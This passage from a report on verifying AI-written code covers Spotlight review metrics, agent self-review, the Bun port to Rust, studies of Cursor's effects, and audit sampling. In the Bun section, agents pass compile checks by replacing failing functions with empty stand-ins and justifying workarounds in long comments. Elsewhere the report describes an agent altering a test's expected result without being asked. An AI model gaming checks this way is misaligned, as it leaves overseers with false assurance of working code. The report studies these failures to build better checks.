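| Clean diffs flagged (calculated) | about 5% | about 38% |

The figures for all diffs are higher because they include diffs with no issues, where a reviewer apparently got credit for not commenting. On the diffs that needed a comment, Spotlight found about one in ten of the known issues.

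Maddila and colleagues report that Spotlight is 2.4 times better at judging whether a diff needs a comment. This figure is 58.2% divided by 23.9%, and it excludes clean diffs. The last row of the table is inferred from the paper's overall scores, assuming they are simple averages. Spotlight flagged faulty diffs 20 percentage points more often than clean ones, compared with 19 points for the existing reviewer. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from flagging more diffs of both kinds. However, Spotlight found the right place three times as often and took under a minute instead of almost six.

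These scores may be too harsh, because a real bug that the human reviewers had missed counted as a false alarm. For the same reason, the test can't show whether either system finds the errors that people overlook. Another language model determined which findings matched, and both systems ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

At these rates, a diff in which Spotlight finds nothing isn't much safer than the average diff. If 30% of a team's diffs had an issue, about 22% of those without findings would still have one. Spotlight is therefore more useful for deciding which diffs to read first than for deciding which to skip.

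Meta nevertheless lets some engineers merge their own changes without a colleague's review when Spotlight and a related check find nothing. Maddila and colleagues report no defects from these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. A handful of reverts could account for the difference, but changes that have passed a filter for low risk should be reverted less often than the rest.

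The related check measures drift, the gap between what the developer asked for and what the agent did. One model infers the developer's intent from the conversation alone, another describes the code without access to the conversation, and a third compares the two. If the check has the developer's original messages, it could catch a rule lost during compaction, such as the one about email addresses. It could also flag an unrequested change to a test.

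On 118 diffs that people had also rated, the check was good at recognising changes that matched the request completely or missed it almost completely, but it recognised only 35% of the diffs with "moderate" drift, where the agent has done most of what the developer wanted. The shop's export would probably fall into that group.

### Agents that review their own code

Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells a separate AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and could benefit from this finding. For most respondents, the agent's review seems to be in addition to human review, because 82% said developers still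 review most or all AI-generated code by hand.

Self-review is risky because the writer and the reviewer may miss the same errors. If two reviewers each catch half of all errors and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the errors get past both. A third such reviewer would reduce that to an eighth. But if every reviewer catches the same half, the other half gets through however many reviewers the team adds.

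Automated reviewers vary in how independent they are of the agent that wrote the code. An agent that reviews its work in the same session still has its reasons for the code in its context. A new session with the same model doesn't, but it may interpret an ambiguous request the same way. A different model may have different habits, though it could have learned the same ones from similar training data.

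A model may plausibly miss its own faults more often than another model would, but the LeadDev survey didn't test this, as it only covered what organisations do. A team can test it on its own code by mixing perhaps 30 agent-written changes in which a fault turned up later with 30 that caused no trouble, then giving all 60 to the model that wrote them and to another model. The team should compare false alarms as well as faults found, because a model that flags everything will catch every fault.

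The reviewing session should get the user's own words as well as the diff, because the diff alone doesn't show that the file must not contain email addresses. It should not get the writing agent's explanation of why the code is right.

### The port of Bun to Rust

The largest public test of these checks so far is a translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought the project in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's creator had an early version of Claude Fable 5 translate 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors that Zig allows. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days from start to merge, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of the model. Sumner works for Anthropic and is describing its product, but Bun's code and history are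 public.

The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read it, or two and a half years of full-time work. Sumner read many parts next to the Zig original and checked that the automated reviewers were doing their job. For everything else he relied on other checks:

- **The old test suite.** It has about 60,000 tests with over a million assertions (individual comparisons of a result with the expected one). They are in TypeScript and run Bun as a finished program, so they worked for both versions. Sumner says no test was skipped or deleted, and he checked that they were really running.
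- **The Rust compiler.** At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed.
- **Two automated reviewers for every change.** Each was a separate Claude session that saw only the diff and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer found code that freed the same memory twice, although the compiler had accepted it.

The agents sometimes passed a check without doing the work it was meant to verify. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He changed the instructions so that reviewers rejected any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

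By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. They had got past the test suite, the compiler and the automated reviewers. Sumner explains four:

| Fault in the Rust version | Effect |
|---|---|
| A necessary step stood inside a check that only runs in debugging builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
| A conversion stopped the program on an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version ignored the last one | Reading certain text files crashed Bun |
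| A temporary limit stayed in the code, so that Bun could store 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million | Large projects crashed |
| Bun replaced colour markers after inserting a package name instead of before | One command printed "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which is hard for both people and models to spot in a side-by-side comparison. The temporary limit, however, was labelled in a comment next to it as a stand-in until a later phase, so searching the diff for words like "until" and "placeholder" might have found it.

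Outsiders found other problems. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) described a function that could leave a reference to invalid memory in code that Rust treats as safe. Rust's guarantees depend on code marked `unsafe`, where the compiler can't check everything, and about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks. According to *2026 W20* (2026), a digest of Bun's changes, the team added Miri in the week of the merge. Miri runs Rust code and reports this type of fault.

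Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a more serious accusation, that somebody altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement that the team didn't delete or skip any tests doesn't rule this out, because someone could keep a test but change its expected result. Running the pre-port test files against the merged code would mostly settle the question.

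The finished program has done well in use. Claude Code has shipped with the Rust version since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy. Prisma, which runs its customers' programs on Bun, found that a memory leak and a deadlock from earlier versions didn't recur in its tests.

But much of the checking fell outside those 11 days. The stable release, announced in *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The team spent part of that time on new features, but it also ran 11 rounds of automated security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests.

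Open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days of July (Lockwood, 2026, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*). The increase suggests that human attention was still scarce, but it doesn't measure the port's quality, because many of the pull requests may concern old bugs or new features. The count of 19 regressions can't be final, since it includes only those noticed within eight weeks, before the stable release. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 more fixed issues in October, but that total alone doesn't show how many came from the port.

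### The case for ending line-by-line review

Maddila and colleagues argue that reading code line by line no longer works at the volume agents produce. The best argument for this view is that people may already be approving a lot of code that nobody has fully understood. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. In that case, teams would lose less than it seems by giving up line-by-line review, and they would have more time for checks that work.

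Careful reading is also less reliable than people tend to assume. Even at a slow pace, people miss many defects, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. An hour of reading checks one diff once, while a good property-based test written in that hour also checks every later change and isn't affected by fatigue. The Bun port is the strongest example, because a year of careful human work on the same translation would probably have introduced regressions too.

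This is convincing where a trustworthy description of correct behaviour already exists. Bun had the original program and a test suite built up over years, and the port was supposed to preserve its behaviour. Most agentic sessions, however, add or change behaviour. In the shop, the rule about email addresses existed only in the developer's message, so the old tests could not have enforced it. Somebody first has to turn such rules into checks and read those checks as carefully as people used to read the code.

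Replacing human readers with automated reviewers has much less support. A system that finds one known issue in ten can't replace a colleague, even if newer models do several times better. A team that stops reading code may also find after a year or two that nobody knows the code well enough to judge the checks.

Teams can reasonably stop requiring a person to read every line of every change, as long as they keep requiring it where an error would be serious and they have no independent check. CodeRabbit already works roughly like this. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. He would have an engineer who owns the affected area review changes to payments, access rules, database structure and interfaces that other teams use.

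### The least checking for each kind of change

The minimums below are a judgment based on what each check can find, and no study has tested them as a set. They are meant for teams that run their existing tests on every change. A team with few tests should read more of the code than the table requires. If a change fits several rows, the strictest one applies.

| Kind of change | Automated checks | What a person must read |
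|---|---|---|
| Wording, colours or layout | Existing tests | The finished page |
| Refactoring or translation that should change no behaviour | The old tests in their earlier versions, type checks, and an automated reviewer in a separate session | Every test that no longer passes, any stand-ins or temporary limits, and a sample of the code |
| Bug fix | A new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | The new test and the fix |
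| New feature with little at stake | Tests based on the user's own words, static analysis, and an automated reviewer | The expected results, the error handling, and any regions the reviewer flagged |
| Calculation that other code relies on | Property-based tests, and a proof if the function is short and important enough | The properties or specification, and every line of the calculation |
| Payments, access rights, personal data, database structure or shared interfaces | All of the checks for a new feature, plus a trial run on a copy of real data where possible | Every line, by somebody who knows that part of the code |
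| Changes to existing tests, switched-off warnings or the settings of a check | The old tests and the old settings, run on the new code | Every changed line, and the request that justifies it |

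## Checking merged code for errors that review missed

Some silent errors will get past all of these checks and into the shared code. A team can count the problems they later cause, as most quality dashboards do, or it can select merged changes and examine them again. Counting takes little work because the data already exist, but it misses errors that nobody notices.

### What each signal can show

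Suppose the shop merges its faulty totals function in October. Nothing crashes, so there is no incident. By December, the monthly summary and the tax report both use the function, so the team can no longer simply undo the change. In January, the accountant finds that revenue doesn't match the bank statements, and a developer corrects the function. The altered refund test then fails because it still expects 100. The team's records contain a bug report and a fix from January, but nothing links them to the October PR.

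The table compares the usual signals. Churn is the share of new code that people rewrite or delete soon after writing it. The delays are rough estimates, not measurements, and depend on how often people use the code.

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses | Usual delay | Effect of rising volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Somebody noticed a problem and could still undo the change | Errors nobody noticed, or that other code already depends on | Hours to days | The share falls if other PRs grow faster |
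| Follow-up fixes | Recently changed code needed repair | Which earlier change was at fault | Days to weeks | More fixes follow any given PR by coincidence |
| Bug reports | Users met a fault and bothered to report it | Wrong results that look right | Weeks to months | Reports lag behind the number of PRs |
| Production incidents | A fault did serious, visible damage | Quiet errors, such as a wrong total | Minutes to months | The count rises even if each change is as safe as before |
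| Churn | New code didn't last | Whether people were repairing it or just continuing the work | The period the measure covers, often a few weeks | More unfinished work raises it |
| Complexity | Code is getting harder to read | Whether the code is right | None | The total rises with the amount of code |

When a team merges more PRs, its revert rate can stay steady or fall even as more errors reach users. If a team goes from 100 PRs a month with two reverts to 300 with four, its revert rate falls from 2% to 1.3% while its users see twice as many breakages. At the company with the doubling target, the revert rate held steady, but He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold and all PRs 1.8-fold.

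Delay causes a similar distortion. Suppose 4% of PRs contain a fault that comes to light after three months, and the team's output grows by 10% a month. The four faults from 100 old PRs then arrive in a month with 133 new ones, and the dashboard shows 3%. If output doubled over the three months, it would show 2%. To avoid this, a team can count each fault in the month when it merged the faulty change. Git helps to find that change:

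```
git blame -w -C -L 40,52 9b3d1f0^ -- shop/totals.py
```

Here `9b3d1f0` is the fix, and lines 40 to 52 are the ones it corrected. Git lists the last change to each line before the fix, ignoring changes in spacing and looking for lines that moved from another file. This doesn't work for the refund error, since Git can't attribute a line that the agent left out. `git log -S"refund" -- shop/` may help there, because it lists the changes that added or removed the word.

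Incidents are also too rare for a small team to conclude much from how many it has. A team that averages two incidents a quarter will have four or more in about one of every seven quarters by chance alone.

### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

Complexity is the one signal a team can measure on the day of the merge, and there is good evidence on how it changes in real projects. Several of the researchers who studied the company with the doubling target had earlier studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file by March 2025 with 1,380 that hadn't but had the same main language and a similar history of activity.

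The study uses a difference-in-differences design. If monthly output rose by 1,000 lines in the adopting projects and by 400 in the comparison projects over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 600 lines. This assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. Nobody can test that directly, but their trends before adoption were similar enough to make it plausible.

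| Measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The averages hide a short burst of speed. In the first month, commits rose by 55.4% and lines added three- to fivefold. After two months, neither was clearly above what the researchers would have expected without Cursor, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. (The paper's discussion section puts the rise in complexity at 25%, which doesn't match its results.)

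Much of that complexity came with the additional code, because the measure adds up complexity across the whole project. In a second analysis that adjusted for project size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. That 9% is the better estimate of how much harder the code itself became to follow. It is consistent with the erosion in the benchmarks, although the benchmark agents also duplicated a lot of code, and these projects show no clear sign of that.

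Rising complexity probably didn't cancel out the gain in speed. He and colleagues calculate that this would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity, far more than they observed. Projects did add fewer lines in the month after their complexity rose. The paper's text gives a 64.5% drop in output when complexity doubles, but the coefficient in its results implies about 39% if both measures are in logarithms. He and colleagues think it likely that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in output persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits that explanation.

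Complexity and warnings increased more in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. This makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increase. But the median project had only three contributors, and Cursor did not make its agent the default until February 2025. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever people were already using. The study also did not count errors. A static-analysis warning may be a false alarm, and complex code can be correct.

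### Whether the next developer pays for it

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain by measuring how long other developers needed to extend it. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

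In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. The experiment detected no disadvantage for the second group, who took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the solution they inherited had been written with AI.

The experiment could easily have missed an effect, though. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With only 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times are also imprecise, because almost half of all participants didn't finish in one sitting and many had to estimate how long they had worked. Borg works for CodeScene, and the experiment used CodeScene's own measure of code quality.

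The two studies can both be right. The experiment covers one feature and one handover over a period of hours, while the Cursor study follows whole projects for months. A single AI-assisted feature may be as easy to extend as any other, even if adding many such features makes a project harder to work on. The experiment also ended in January 2025, before most developers had used a coding agent. It provides little evidence about a 400-line diff whose author made few of the decisions. Participants in the second phase had no particular reason to notice a silent error in the code they inherited.

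### Incident figures from vendors

Much larger effects appear in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). Faros sells software that analyses data from engineering teams. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the report draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros reports these changes with high AI adoption:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
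| Bugs per PR | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per PR | +242.7% |

A chart in Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* presents the report's output figures as changes "from low to high AI adoption". This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between low and high adoption. Teams that use AI heavily may be building newer products, growing faster or keeping better records of incidents. Faros also warns that its 2025 and 2026 reports cover different samples, so the difference between them isn't a trend.

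The incident figures are also hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per PR by 242.7%, the number of PRs must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that the rate of merged PRs rose by 16.2%. Faros may have averaged the ratios of many teams, so a few teams with hardly any PRs could have skewed the result. The bug figures are safer to quote because they are much more consistent, since 54% more bugs with 16.2% more PRs gives about 33% more bugs per PR.

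The problem gets worse when others repeat the figure. In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe says the 242.7% increase comes from data on more than 10,000 developers, when the sample was 22,000. He combines it with a 98% rise in merged PRs from a different report and concludes that teams have doubled their merge rates while breaking things three times as often. Multiplied together, the two increases would mean almost seven times as many incidents, but Faros' own monthly count rose by 57.9%.

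A company's own account of an outage can be stronger evidence than such averages if it identifies the change that caused the failure and explains how that change got past tests and review. Readers also need to know how much of the company's code AI writes. If agents make 80% of the changes, about 80% of outages will trace back to their work even if they are as careful as people. The published explanations of Bun's regressions are useful because they identify the fault, and the project's records show which tests and reviews the code had passed. A team can keep the same kind of record for its own incidents, noting who wrote the change, whether anyone read it, and how long the fault was in the code before it caused damage.

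### Testing whether anyone understands the code

A team may have no incidents and still be unable to explain its own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing for this directly at leading AI companies.

An independent auditor picks a finished piece of work, such as an experiment or a component, and studies it. The auditor then questions the people responsible for it, at short notice and for up to about 90 minutes. Those people may use AI tools to find and display files but not to produce answers. At least one of them has to be able to explain each important part, including how it fails. If nobody can, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until somebody understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything.

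An invented case in the paper shows how questioning can expose a silent error. A team has built a program that ranks test runs and automatically passes on the best one. Every test has passed, and a colleague has reviewed every PR. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team lead answers that the program leaves it out. The auditor asks to see where the code does this, and it turns out that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could win.

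Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time. Most teams can't spare that much time, but anyone can use the basic method, which is to spend ten minutes asking the person who approved a change to explain what it does when something fails.

#### Review in open-source AI projects

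The paper also measures how much people review code in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. It compares early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. About 17% of the PRs in the last quarter had visible traces of AI. This is a minimum for AI use, because many tools leave no trace.

Reviewers looked at about 80% of the PRs without traces of AI throughout the study period. For PRs with traces, the rate was usually lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. These figures count every PR equally, so the busiest repositories dominate them. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors, the gap disappeared, and in June 2026 the two rates were 78.1% and 78.2%. People in a typical project therefore seem to review AI-assisted PRs as often as others, while some very busy projects review them less.

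Comments per changed line fell much further. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they left 1.44 on AI-assisted PRs (36% of the earlier rate) and 1.82 on other PRs (46%). Most of this fall is because PRs got larger. The paper's counts imply that the average reviewed PR had about 370 changed lines in early 2024, and that the average AI-assisted one had about 770 in June 2026. Some of those lines were in automatically generated files that nobody would comment on. Comments per reviewed PR fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1.

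The least-reviewed changes came from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 PRs in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' PRs in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, although the drop was smaller in repositories that were active throughout. The researchers chose the accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether AI wrote the code. A team looking for its own unread code could start with its busiest accounts.

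### Re-examining a random sample

To estimate how many faulty changes get through, a team can pick merged changes at random and have somebody examine each one much more closely than in an ordinary review. This doesn't depend on users noticing anything. If a share p of merged changes is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen changes are all fine is

(1 − p)^n

If 3% of changes are faulty, the chance that an audit of 100 changes finds no faults is just under 5%. So if the audit finds none, the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the fault rate after an audit that finds no faults is 3 divided by the number of changes audited.

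This limit holds only if the auditor recognises every faulty change, and no auditor does. If the auditor recognises a share d of them, the correct limit is the original one divided by d. For an auditor who recognises half, it is about 6%.

| Changes examined, none found faulty | Limit if the audit finds every faulty change | If it finds half | If it finds a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 48% |
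| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

Many merged PRs could be faulty even if an audit finds no faults. If the ten engineers together change 5,000 lines a day and the average PR is 250 lines, they merge about 1,200 PRs in a quarter of 60 working days. At the 5.9% limit, up to about 70 of those could be faulty.

To estimate d, the share of faulty changes that the auditor catches, somebody can secretly add ten changes with known faults to the sample, such as old changes that later caused problems. If the auditor finds five, the best estimate of d is a half, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. This estimate is crude, but it's better than assuming the audit finds everything.

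The work is slow. At 100 lines an hour, half the usual pace, 100 PRs of 250 lines take 250 hours. A small team could examine 30 a quarter in 75 hours and combine the results over a year, if its way of working stays much the same. This command picks 30 at random, provided each PR appears as one entry in the history of `main`:

```
git log --first-parent --since="3 months ago" --format=%h main | shuf -n 30
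```

Nobody should replace a sampled change because it is dull or difficult, since the calculation is only valid for a random sample. The auditor should be someone who neither wrote nor approved the change, and needs to see the original request as well as the diff. The team should agree beforehand on what counts as a fault. "Behaviour that we would have corrected before merging" is a reasonable definition, and it excludes matters of style.

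A sample from the whole project may contain only a few changes to sensitive code. If payment code matters most, the team should draw a separate sample from changes to that code, and the resulting limit will apply only to those changes.

The same formula shows how many changes a team has to examine to find a problem. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cases would fail, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If the audit misses half of the failures, the team needs 45 audits for the same chance.

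### When the audit finds a fault

If the auditor reaches the October PR and notices that `order_total` no longer accounts for refunds, the first job is to find out what the error has affected since the merge. Correcting `order_total` fixes future reports, but the shop has already sent wrong figures to its accountant and perhaps to the tax office. If the error had been including email addresses in the export, someone would have to find out who had downloaded the file.

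Next, the team should look for code that was written to compensate for the error. For example, a developer who saw a discrepancy in November may have subtracted refunds in the monthly summary. Once the function is fixed, refunds will be subtracted twice. Searching for every use of the function and then testing the complete path from order to report should find such cases.

The agent may have made the same mistake elsewhere, so it makes sense to check the other changes from the same session, then search the project for the same pattern, such as other tests whose expected values the agent changed without being asked. These extra changes are not part of the random sample, so faults in them don't count towards the estimated rate.

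The auditor should still finish the sample. If the auditor finds one faulty change in 100, the best estimate of the fault rate is 1%, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 4.7%. If the audit finds only half of all faulty changes, the upper limit is about 9%. One fault is therefore no reason to stop using agents, but it should lead to a new check. For the refund error, that could be a test that fails on the October code. If the auditor finds several faults in the same part of the code, somebody who knows that part should read every change to it until the auditor finds no faults in a later sample.
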